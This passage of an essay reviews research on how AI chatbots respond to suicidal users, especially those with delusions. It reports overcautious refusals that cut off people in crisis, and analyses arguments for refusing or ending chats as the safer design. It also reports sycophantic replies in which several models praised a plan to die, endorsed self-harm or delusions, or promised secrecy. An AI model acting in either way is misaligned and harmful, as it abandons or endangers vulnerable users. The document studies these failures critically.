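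Even a correct flag is little help in predicting what a person will do. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Detection also doesn't guarantee a good reply. In *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026), models engaged more when told that a post expressed suicidal ideation, but their replies were not reliably safer.

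### Risk notes and privacy

A note that someone has been suicidal is among the most sensitive kinds of personal data. In a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz point out that AI systems lack protections equivalent to American medical privacy law, and that users often can't tell how long a company keeps what they disclose or whether it trains models on it. A leak could damage someone's job or family life, and an abusive partner with access to the account could exploit the note, as critics feared stalkers would do with Samaritans Radar.

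Keeping notes could also discourage the honesty they depend on. Some people already hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being hospitalised against their will, and they may do the same with an assistant that keeps records. Notes can also go out of date quickly. Saltz and Leibowicz observe that people can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation, and that clinicians debate whether risk labels do more harm than good.

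The case for keeping notes is that previous suicide attempts and self-harm are among the most reliable signs of future risk, and most AI systems have no record of them. Many assistants also have a general memory, which Saltz and Leibowicz warn can carry a delusion from one conversation to the next. Remembering that a user wanted to die is more important than remembering the user's theory about the coming collapse.

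The privacy objection rules out permanent or secret notes, but not every note. If the service already stores the conversation, a summary adds little information, though it turns a passing remark into a record of risk. That seems acceptable if the record is short, expires soon, is not shared with anyone else, and can be read and corrected by the user. OpenAI's announcement says that the summaries are narrow in scope and kept for a limited time, but it does not specify how long or mention any way for users to see, correct or delete them.

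Openness matters even more with someone like the writer of the example message, who would probably see a hidden file on their state of mind as part of the conspiracy. An assistant could instead bring up the note openly: "Last week you told me you'd rather be gone before the collapse. Is that still how you feel?" The writer would then know what the assistant had remembered and could tell it if their feelings had changed.

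## Why models notice distress but fail to act on it

A model can correctly judge that a user wants to die and still write a reply that does nothing about it or even approves. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls this the recognition-intervention gap and reports that, in some models, it becomes much wider when the user's distress is tied to a delusion. The example message also ties the wish to die to a belief about the world.

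### The same distress with and without a delusion

Researchers cannot easily tell from real chat logs whether a delusion changes how a model responds, because people with delusions may also be more distressed or describe their distress differently. Aquilina and colleagues therefore simulated pairs of conversations in which the same person went through the same stages of distress, once with a delusion and once without.

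Researchers collected 40 published accounts of people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced, then had a language model recombine details from them into 30 fictional people aged 17 to 68. Each person had one of three delusions: that they were in a real relationship with the chatbot, that the chatbot was conscious, or that they had a divine mission. Another language model played these people in conversations of 16 exchanges. Each conversation opened with small talk, and the person grew steadily more distressed. In the last four exchanges, the person hinted at suicide, self-harm or harming someone else.

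The full study has 4,200 conversations with six models. Two are commercial (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5), and four are open models, which anyone can download and run. Another model graded every reply. Its grades for whether a reply pointed the person towards professional or social support closely matched those of human raters. The table shows how often replies pointed to such support in the last four exchanges.

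| Model | Without a delusion | With a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 6% |

These figures combine three schedules in which distress grew at different speeds, though speed made little difference on average. On the schedule that gave each stage four exchanges, OLMo's rate fell from 37.2% to 8.3%, the 4.5-fold drop that Aquilina and colleagues highlight. OLMo's rates are higher when they count whole conversations, because a single suggestion of outside help is enough. OLMo made at least one during the last four exchanges in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one.

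Not all language models, therefore, show this gap. Users' delusions barely affected the two commercial models, and Llama-3.3-70B suggested help slightly more often when the user had a delusion. Model size cannot fully explain the differences, since Qwen3-30B did worse than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the commercial models learned from examples that reward comforting a person without endorsing a false belief, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to check this.

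For example, in one version of a conversation, a fictional school principal told OLMo that the world would probably be better off without them. OLMo said it was sorry, told the principal that they mattered to their family, and suggested talking to a friend, a counsellor or a doctor. In the other version, the principal believed they were on a divine mission, announced a specific plan to die and called it obedience to God. OLMo praised their faith and did not suggest seeking help.

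The second statement was more explicit than the first, so a vague warning does not explain OLMo's failure. Vagueness does not explain the results across the whole study either, because in the last four exchanges, words associated with suicide were slightly more common in the conversations with delusions.

### Why rating the distress did not help

To find out whether the open models had noticed the distress, Aquilina and colleagues told them to rate it before replying. The top rating covered any suicidal thoughts. In the last four exchanges, every model gave that rating to at least 93% of messages without a delusion and at least 88% of messages with one.

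This shows that the models can recognise distress when asked to look for it. The lack of such a request in ordinary use might contribute to their failures, but it is probably not the whole cause. The researchers added each rating to the instructions that the model read before it replied, and this did not solve the problem.

Asking models to rate distress helped only in conversations without a delusion. There, the open models suggested outside help in 58% of replies during the last four exchanges, up from 47%. With a delusion, the figure went from 36% to 38%. Aquilina and colleagues write that asking for the rating "backfires" under delusion, but their averages show almost no effect.

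Even when no delusion was involved, a correct rating sometimes did not change how the model responded. Qwen gave the top rating to a 61-year-old widow and noted that she intended to die. It then praised her courage and promised not to call anyone, because she had asked it not to.

### Going along with the user's premises

The widow's case is an example of sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Sycophancy takes several forms, and Aquilina and colleagues wanted to know which of them interferes with helping.

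They had GPT-5.4 label 1,200 replies from 50 matched pairs of conversations for three kinds of sycophancy: accepting the user's premises without challenge, offering emotional comfort, and hedging instead of giving clear guidance. For each reply in the last four exchanges, they counted how many replies in a row showed each behaviour.

Accepting premises was the only behaviour whose effect seemed to reverse when a conversation involved a delusion. Longer runs of acceptance correlated with slightly more suggestions of outside help in conversations without a delusion (+0.26), but with fewer in conversations with one (−0.44). After at least four accepting replies in a row, models suggested help 60.3% of the time in conversations without a delusion and 23.9% in conversations with one.

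The reversal makes sense given what the model is accepting. Accepting that a user is exhausted and can't cope gives the model a good reason to suggest help, but accepting that God has asked them to die removes that reason, because under that premise nothing is wrong. Aquilina and colleagues call the result "narrative debt". Each premise the model leaves unchallenged makes it harder to object later, since objecting would contradict what it has already said.

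In one conversation, a fictional student told Qwen he had stopped going out and now spent his time talking to the chatbot. Qwen told him this was a deliberate choice, not isolation. Four exchanges later he disclosed self-harm, and Qwen described it as a form of connection. By the end, Qwen was encouraging him to leave home and had never suggested that he talk to anyone else.

Longer runs of emotional comfort were associated with less help, by about the same amount in delusional and matched conversations, so comfort can't explain why delusions made such a difference. But comfort was more dangerous when users were delusional. Between 73% and 81% of the open models' comforting replies to delusional users also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% in the matched conversations.

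The evidence for narrative debt is weaker than the correlations suggest, since they appear to pool all six models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 rarely accepted a delusional premise and nearly always suggested help, while OLMo and Qwen did the reverse. This difference between models alone would produce a negative correlation, even if nothing built up during a conversation. A better test would use two copies of the same conversation, insert a challenge to the delusion halfway through one, and compare the same model's replies at the end of each. Aquilina and colleagues present narrative debt as a hypothesis.

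### Checking for delusions

If models fail because they accept the user's premises, they should do better when something draws their attention to those premises. Aquilina and colleagues tested this by having the open models decide whether the user held a delusion, write themselves a recommendation on how to respond, and then reply.

This worked better than anything else they tried. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for confirming delusions fell from 0.88 to 0.60, and the score for enabling harm fell from 0.49 to 0.33. The share of replies in the last four exchanges that suggested outside help rose from 36% to 45%, still slightly below the same models' 47% without a delusion or extra prompting.

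Both steps seem to matter. Writing a recommendation without first making an assessment had almost no effect. Identifying the delusion without writing a recommendation reduced confirmation of delusions to 0.66 but raised suggestions of help only to 39%. Rating the distress and then writing a recommendation raised them somewhat more, to 43%, but only 3.7% of those recommendations mentioned anything related to delusions. They tended to advise listening and validating, which is sensible for ordinary distress. Following such advice, Llama-3.1-8B told a fictional student who had stopped eating not to worry about physical hunger.

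The method depends on the model recognising a delusion in the first place, and some of the models were bad at it.

| Model | Delusional messages missed | Other messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 80% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 21% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 11% |

OLMo badly needed the check and usually failed to detect the delusion. Llama-3.1-8B made the opposite mistake. When a worried woman wanted to try sage and lavender oil for her sick mother, it labeled this a delusion about a divine mission and questioned her beliefs instead of comforting her.

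Even Qwen's 3% would be too high for everyday use. If 0.07% of users have a delusion, in line with OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania, a group of 10,000 would include seven people with one. Checking each person once, with Qwen's error rates, would find five or six of the seven and wrongly flag about 300 others. The researchers also made the task easier than in real life by telling the models to look for three specific delusions, none of which clearly matches "It's all rigged."

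### Beliefs the matched study left out

The three delusions in the study were all about the chatbot or a divine mission. The study did not include persecutory delusions, or users who were simply nihilistic or believed in a conspiracy theory, so its results do not show how the same models would answer the example message.

The findings on premises could apply in two ways. A model could treat the message as an expression of despair, as it would in a conversation without a delusion, and accepting that the writer feels hopeless might lead it to suggest help. Or it could treat the message as a description of the world. Once a model has agreed that collapse is certain and that hotlines are part of the plot, suggesting a hotline would contradict its earlier replies. Persecutory beliefs may be harder for models to handle than the beliefs in the study because they rule out help directly, or easier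 if models are more familiar with a hidden enemy as a warning sign than with a divine calling.

The simulated users are another limitation. They had instructions to react with excitement or deeper conviction whenever the chatbot agreed with their delusion, and never to correct what it said about itself. A real person might have doubts or get bored. The conversations were also much shorter than the six weeks the Belgian man spent talking to Eliza.

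Finally, like most chatbot studies, this one graded only the replies. By its standard, giving the writer of the example message a helpline number would count as a success, even though the writer has already rejected the helpline.

### What a long history does

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested the belief that reality is a computer simulation, which is closer to "it's all rigged", in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. They also used a much longer conversation.

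In September 2025, one of the researchers spent 116 turns talking to GPT-5 while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man. The conversation began with philosophical speculation. By the end, the chatbot had taken a name and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. The researchers then gave this history to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side, followed by a new message from Lee. They wrote 16 such messages, each designed to tempt a model into a different mistake. They sent 12 of these with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116, and the other four only after all 116.

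Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for several risky and several safe behaviours, without knowing which model had written it. The models fell into two groups. Average risk scores were 1.91 for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 1.60 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 1.51 for GPT-4o, but 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for GPT-5.2 Instant.

A longer conversation history made some models less safe and others safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok's was already 1.65 on the first message. GPT-5.2 and Claude became safer. With no history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated delusional statements as metaphor or philosophy, and its safety score was 1.71. After 50 turns, it had enough evidence to identify Lee as unwell, and the score rose to 2.71. Claude's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full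 history.

The behavior of Claude and GPT-5.2 is a problem for the strongest version of the narrative debt idea. Both were given dozens of earlier turns, presented as their own, that accepted Lee's premises. They still changed course, often after admitting that earlier replies had been a mistake. Accepting a premise may make it harder for some models to object later, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

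One of the four messages sent after the full history was about suicide. Lee described his death metaphorically, as a transformation into something higher, and asked what was on the other side. GPT-4o answered as though death were a new beginning. Grok praised his readiness and encouraged him. In five more runs of the same test, Grok affirmed the idea four times and hedged once. Claude used Lee's metaphor to respond that metamorphosis in nature continues a life rather than ending it. The researchers never sent this message without the history, so they can't say how much the history contributed to the worst answers.

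Gemini's answer to the same message is the most instructive failure because it did argue against suicide. It told Lee that destroying his body would cut his connection to the system, and that it needed him. Both arguments depend on the simulation being real. Nicholls and colleagues point out that if Lee decided Gemini had misunderstood the rules of the simulation, he would have no reason left to stay alive. An assistant would make the same mistake with the example message if it replied that there is no hurry because the collapse is probably still years away. It would be accepting that the collapse will happen and making the writer's survival depend on the date.

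Gemini also showed a gap between noticing distress and acting on it. When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test and asked Gemini to assess it, Gemini said it had missed the signs of a mental health crisis and taken part in the delusions. GPT-4o, asked the same, defended its replies. Gemini could evidently recognise the crisis when asked to judge the conversation from outside, much as the open models could rate distress correctly without acting on the rating.

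The riskier models also showed some caution. When Lee proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication, all five models advised him to talk to his prescriber. Nicholls and colleagues think developers may have trained for that specific danger after bad publicity. GPT-4o gave the advice but accepted Lee's claim that the medication was dulling his perception of the simulation. Such training can teach a model to recognize a familiar risk but leave it unable to question the belief behind that risk.

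The study also helps distinguish sycophancy from flattery. Raters scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion and found little praise in any model's replies. Praise did not consistently accompany risky behaviour, and some of the most harmful replies contained none. Removing compliments from a model's replies could therefore leave its acceptance of delusions unchanged.

The results rest on few replies. Each model answered each message once at each length of conversation history, apart from a few repeats, and the statistical comparisons rely on the 12 messages that the researchers used throughout. They collected the replies in December 2025, without the standing instructions that a consumer app would add. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

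### Replies to real users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and about 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

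A language model labelled the messages. Because suicidal statements are so sensitive, two of the researchers read every message the model had marked as suicidal, and they confirmed 69 out of 81. The chatbots acknowledged the person's painful feelings in 66.2% of these cases. They discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56.4%, so they did neither in more than four cases out of ten. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The figures overlap because a chatbot could do more than one of these things.

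The chatbots did worse when users talked about hurting other people. They discouraged violence in response to 16.7% of the 82 confirmed messages about it. Moore and colleagues put the rate at which the chatbots encouraged violence at 33.3% in a chart and in the introduction, but at 17% in the text of the results. The lower figure may be a mistake, since the rate at which the chatbots discouraged violence also rounds to 17%.

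More than 70% of the chatbots' messages in these logs showed some form of sycophancy, and 37.5% told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. In all but one log, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or implied that it was conscious. Conversations continued more than 50% longer after such messages than after others. These claims may keep people talking, but users who are already absorbed may also be more likely to prompt them. If the claims do prolong conversations, sycophancy would also give a model more time to accept a user's premises.

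These logs cannot show how often chatbots fail suicidal users in general, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm and had no comparison group. The 69 messages also came from at most 19 people, so a few users could have a large effect on the percentages. But the logs confirm that chatbots have encouraged real people in crisis, and that the failures in the simulations are not just a product of artificial users.

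### Recovering from a conversation that has gone wrong

A new model often has to continue from an old model's mistakes, because users can carry on with the same chat after an update. Anthropic tests for this with a technique called prefilling, in which a newer model continues a real conversation from the middle. The conversations are about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, and users shared them through the feedback button. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies and sometimes handled the conversation badly. The newer model reads those replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction.

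In results from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 scored slightly lower, 86%, on Anthropic's ordinary long-conversation test, but the two tests use different scenarios. Anthropic thinks its scores on long conversations improved partly because newer models are better at acknowledging a user's beliefs without reinforcing them, a skill Aquilina and colleagues found missing in the weaker open models.

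Anthropic ran the same kind of test on conversations in which older models may have been sycophantic, and the scores were far lower. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic did not select conversations that had gone wrong, so some may not have needed correcting. Even so, it said all three models had significant room for improvement.

The difference between the two tests matters for someone like the writer of the example message. A statement such as "I'd rather be gone" is a clear signal for a model to respond differently, but it may follow hours of talk about a rigged world with no such signal, in which a sycophantic model accepts one premise after another. A model could do well on Anthropic's suicide test and still repeatedly agree that everything is hopeless.

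Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found that this can seem excessive to users. In tests by Aquilina and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 never enabled harm, but it was more dismissive than GPT-5.5 in conversations with delusional users, scoring 0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.5 was just as safe, so a model can push back without being cold. Wording that does this, called non-collusive empathy, acknowledges what a person feels without agreeing with the false belief attached to it.

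### Newer models

The gap once affected leading commercial models too. In October 2025, OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 before and after an update. On difficult conversations in which users expressed an intent to harm themselves, the August version scored 0.874 out of 1 and the updated version scored 0.933. On difficult mental health conversations, a category OpenAI reports alongside its figures for psychosis and mania, the scores were 0.273 and 0.926. So for about two months, ChatGPT's main model usually responded well to a plain statement of suicidal intent but failed most of the mental health tests. A version of GPT-5 from before the update also helped build Lee's delusion in the study by Nicholls and colleagues.

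A rise that large within two months suggests that developers can fix much of the problem by training for it. The cases were also chosen to be hard, so they don't represent everyday use.

Results for more recent models are less specific. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. The example message is such a case, since it requests nothing harmful. But OpenAI reports this as a general finding and does not single out suicidal users.

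Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe uneven progress. Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in long conversations, though its harm-reduction replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well in long conversations as Mythos 5, one of the June models that had done worse with talk of suicide, and somewhat worse than Mythos 5 on single harmful requests. These comparisons cover many kinds of harmful request, so they can't show whether either model has become better or worse at responding to suicidal users.

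The standing instructions in Anthropic's own app, Claude.ai, improved the results for all of these Claude models. A company that builds a companion or therapy app on the same model has to write its own instructions, and if it leaves out the safety guidance, its users get the model's weaker behaviour.

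## Refusing to continue

A developer who doubts that a model can answer suicidal users safely can make it refuse. Refusal can mean withholding dangerous information, declining to discuss suicide at all, or ending the conversation so that the person can't write anything more in it. The case for withholding dangerous information is strong, but the other two are harder to defend because they also cut off the person.

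### Withholding dangerous information

Someone in a crisis may act on what they read. Deaths by the same method rise after celebrity suicides, which is a good reason to leave suicide methods out of every reply. The person loses almost nothing, because they don't need to know about methods to stay alive.

In 2024, the leading chatbots were already fairly good at withholding direct answers to the riskiest questions about suicide. For a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and rated the risk of each, from requests for statistics up to requests for instructions. In October 2024 they asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, then sorted the 9,000 replies into direct and indirect answers, as 404 Media reported. None of the chatbots directly answered any question in the highest risk group, according to HealthDay.

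The chatbots were worse at judging the questions in between. Their odds of answering directly did not differ statistically between low-risk, medium-risk and high-risk questions. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. McBain thought Google might have gone too far, according to Ortutay (2025), who covered the study for the Associated Press.

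Those models are long out of date, so the study is now mostly useful as history. It also tested questions rather than disclosures, so it can't show how the chatbots would have responded to someone who said they wanted to die. At least one company's models now rarely refuse questions needlessly. Anthropic found that its late-2025 models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide, such as questions about prevention research. Its test of longer conversations treats both refusing too much and sharing too much as faults.

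### Declining the subject

OpenAI once had a much broader rule. According to TIME, its July 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm outright, with a reply such as "I can't answer that".

The best argument for such a rule is that a bad answer can be worse than none. When the fictional widow in the delusion study said she intended to die, Qwen praised her courage, and a flat refusal would have been better. A fixed rule is also easy to check. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, generally favors good judgement over rules, but it accepts that rules make most sense where mistakes are very serious, as they are in replies to suicidal people.

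Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed ten mental health professionals about refusals by AI systems, and most of what they heard supported handing people over to human care. One clinician argued that it is best to defer to a professional because nobody can know how a user will interpret what an AI writes. She admitted that the user might take this as the AI giving up on them, but thought any other reply could be misread too.

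Declining the subject also makes sense in a narrow product. A shop's customer service assistant is poorly suited to a long conversation about wanting to die, and the shop probably has no one who could check how it went. Anthropic lets businesses restrict Claude to their own subject, within limits. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business has instructed.

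The argument is weaker for a general assistant, because people already use it to talk about their lives, and a rule against discussing suicide would apply just when the subject matters most. Askell and Carlsmith also warn that training a model to follow a narrow rule can change its behavior more broadly. If developers train a model to recommend professional help even when this isn't in the person's interest, the model may learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. Banning the subject of suicide to protect the company could plausibly have the same effect.

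### Ending the conversation

In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died that April, sued OpenAI. They say in the lawsuit that ChatGPT should automatically end conversations when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

The demand is understandable, because a chatbot that has stopped replying can't say something worse, and the company that stopped it can defend itself more easily in court. Ending the chat could also interrupt the kind of conversation the Belgian man had with Eliza, in which each reply took him a little further.

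By then OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction. Its May 2024 guidelines said the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" when users brought up such subjects. According to Futurism, the rule also asked the assistant to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources where applicable. Much of that could have come from a crisis counsellor's training. But Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Raine family, told TIME that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safeguards to keep people engaged. The rule could serve both clinical and commercial purposes, and we can't tell from its wording which mattered more to OpenAI or whether ChatGPT followed it.

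The family's proposal is narrower than a ban on the subject and would not affect the example message, which mentions no method. However, it would cut off some of the people in most danger. One clinician whom Tang and colleagues interviewed said she becomes more concerned when a suicidal person has a plan, and even more concerned when they have the means to carry it out. An automatic rule would close the chat when someone starts to describe a plan, which is when the assistant has the strongest reason to keep them talking.

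Refusing might not even end the risky conversation, because the user can open a new chat or a different app. After ChatGPT refused, one user in the same interviews switched to Gemini, which she felt could at least guide her somehow.

Abuse is a separate reason to end a chat. Some Claude models can end conversations with abusive users in Anthropic's own app, partly because the company is unsure whether its models have interests that deserve protection. But eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* reports that Claude will not use this ability if "users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others". Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm likewise says the company designed Claude to remain supportive when users express distress.

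The exception is sensible, but its effect depends on how a model interprets "imminent". Suppose the writer of the example message added a string of insults. The message mentions no plan, so a model could reasonably decide that the risk was not imminent and end the chat. It would be safer to keep the chat open until the assistant had asked what the writer meant. eWeek notes that users can start a new chat immediately, so ending this one would gain little, and the writer would lose the conversation in which they had said they wanted to die.

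### How people experience refusals

Tang and colleagues first surveyed 53 Americans, of whom 32 used AI systems for mental health support and 21 were professionals. Each read accounts of refusals and rated their effects on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave an average of 4.07, and users gave 3.64. Both averages are close to the midpoint of 4, so on average neither group considered refusals very harmful or very helpful. Ratings varied widely, and people expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the immediate ones (3.49).

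The interviews with six users and the ten professionals show why the immediate effects can be bad. Users said that a system that had seemed attentive suddenly withdrew its support when it refused to continue. One felt ashamed, as though she had said something inappropriate. Another became angry and sad, and compared it to losing a friend. A third was told to see a doctor after only remarking that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The change of tone made him wonder what the system might do with his information, since it no longer seemed to be on his side.

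A gentler refusal did not always help. Some systems switch to stock phrases or change the subject without saying that they are refusing. Once one user had learned to recognise this, she found it worse than a blunt refusal, because she could no longer tell which sentences were the assistant's usual voice and which were a safety script. Her preference supports the advice in Claude's constitution that a model should be open about what it is declining to do, even if it does not give its reasons.

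But refusals were sometimes useful. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and said a refusal could show him that he was getting too worked up.

There were only six users, all volunteers, and several of the refusals they described had nothing to do with suicide. Tang and colleagues took the survey's scenarios mainly from online complaints, which they acknowledge lean towards bad experiences. They also count steering the user towards another topic as a refusal. Their study is good evidence of how a refusal can hurt, but not of how often this happens.

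For the example message, a refusal might read:

> "I'm sorry, but I can't continue with this topic. Please contact a crisis line or a mental health professional."

The reply is polite and contains nothing false, but it closes the subject without asking what "gone" means, and it offers the one thing the writer asked not to be sent. The writer could easily conclude that nobody will listen, or that what they said was too shameful to discuss.

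A clinician in the interviews similarly predicted that a hopeless or depressed person would probably take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". This is a professional's opinion, and extending it to someone with conspiratorial beliefs is an inference. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether refusals make people more suicidal or more suspicious. A test could give people with strong conspiracy beliefs, but no current suicidal thoughts, either a refusal or an open reply to a lesser personal problem, then measure how willing they were to tell anyone else about it.

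### Withdrawing without refusing

An assistant can also disengage without refusing anything. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 American therapists and trainees to play suicidal clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each of the five fictional clients disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and a stressful event. They disclosed one per message, and the order varied by client. After every reply, the therapist recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, suggested help and invited the person to say more.

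The model was nearly always kind and nearly always encouraged the person to reach out to someone, but it invited them to keep talking in only 14% of its 829 replies. These invitations became less common as the conversation went on. For a disclosure of past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first message to 0.8% in the seventh (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3.5%). Over the same messages, the model became more likely to name the danger.

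Judd and colleagues presented the study at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Most of them work at Sentio University, and in its summary, *New Sentio Research*, they call the pattern the reverse of clinical practice.

The design doesn't fully support the main finding that the model withdrew as users disclosed more risk. Every message added a risk factor, so the conversations with the most risk were always the longest. OLMo might also issue fewer invitations late in a long chat about gardening. A comparison with seven harmless messages, or with one disclosure followed by small talk, would separate the effects of risk and length. The overall rate of 14% is poor whatever caused the decline.

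The study covers one model, OLMo, released in April 2025, and measured agreement with clinical guidelines, not effects on users. For hopelessness, the risk factor closest to the example message, the estimated chance that OLMo would invite the user to continue talking was about 20%, with a confidence interval from 8% to 42%. Even at the top of that range, OLMo would not have invited most users who expressed hopelessness to continue.

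### Why less refusal did not make replies safer

Goel and colleagues tested whether making models refuse less would help. They used eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and three sets of social media posts: 1,504 from r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 from a collection made for detecting self-harm, and 243 from X that mentioned self-harm.

Each model answered each post under four conditions: the post alone, the post with a label describing its suicidal or self-harm content, the post with instructions that clinicians had helped to write, and the post with both the label and the instructions. Another AI model then judged whether each reply was a refusal and checked it for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, stigmatising them, giving wrong information or agreeing uncritically. Any reply with at least one fault counted as risky.

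When models were given only the post, refusal was mainly a problem in a few small or older ones. Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B 9% to 19%. GPT-4o-mini did so for 3% to 7%, and most of the others almost never did. Risky replies were much more common. On the r/SuicideWatch posts, 18% to 64% of replies had at least one fault, so many models engaged with the person but still answered badly.

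Adding the label made models refuse less often. Llama's refusal rate on r/SuicideWatch posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. But on these posts, the share of risky replies rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none.

| Model | Risky replies, post alone | Risky replies, post with label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% |
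| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% |

Results on the other two sets of posts were more mixed, perhaps because those posts were labeled only as concerning self-harm, while the r/SuicideWatch posts were labeled with themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden.

Gemma's replies to the X posts show how more engagement can go wrong. The label indicated that a post was serious but not how to respond to it. With the label, Gemma overlooked the person's distress about half as often. But the share of replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%, because Gemma recommended irrelevant or unreliable services or pushed for a more drastic response than the post called for.

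Goel and colleagues also suppressed refusal directly in two of the models. Outright refusals almost disappeared, but risky replies became more common in five of six comparisons, and the replies mentioned suicide or self-harm less often. Their analysis suggests that models refuse suicidal people who have asked for nothing harmful partly because of a general tendency to refuse harmful requests.

The clinicians' instructions worked far better. They describe three levels of concern. In a crisis, the model should focus on immediate safety, crisis services and people the person trusts. When concern is elevated, it should acknowledge the person's feelings, ask directly whether they are safe and encourage them to seek support. Otherwise, it should respond with empathy and avoid treating the conversation as an emergency. With these instructions alone, the share of risky replies fell significantly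 in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three datasets), and the models most prone to refusing refused less often. With both the instructions and the label, the share of risky replies fell in all 24 comparisons, to between 1.9% and 3.3% on the r/SuicideWatch posts.

That is a very large improvement for about a page of text, although the scoring probably overstates it. The instructions ask for some of the same things the checklist rewards, such as attention to what the person has disclosed. The checklist also gives a useless phone number the same weight as agreement with a reason to die.

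A refusal can still get a low risk score. In a follow-up on self-harm posts, Phi-4-mini originally refused about half of them. With the instructions, it still refused or deflected 18.5%, but only 4.8% of its replies counted as risky. At least one reply in eight therefore turned the person away without being counted as risky, so a low risk score doesn't mean that the person would have felt heard.

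All the posts were single messages, and the researchers did not select them for nihilistic or conspiratorial content. It would take a longer test to show whether the instructions still work after an hour of talk about the world being rigged.

### Partial refusal

Goel and colleagues conclude that a model should decide whether to refuse based on the specific help a person asks for, not merely because the message mentions suicide. A partial refusal does this by withholding only what could hurt the person.

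The example message asks for nothing, but suppose that the writer's next message asked for help with dying. The assistant could answer:

> "I won't help you with that. I do want to keep talking about what's going on. When you say you'd rather be gone, are you thinking of killing yourself?"

In the first sentence, the assistant refuses the request completely. It does so briefly and without scolding, and it is open about what it will not do, which matters to a person who is looking for hidden motives. The rest makes clear that the assistant is not rejecting the person.

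Most of the reasons for refusing support a partial refusal at least as well as they support ending the conversation. The Raine family's proposal is about methods, which a partial refusal withholds. The company may still be liable for what the assistant writes next, but closing the chat on someone who has just disclosed a plan would also look bad in court, particularly if it was clear from the logs that the system had detected the danger.

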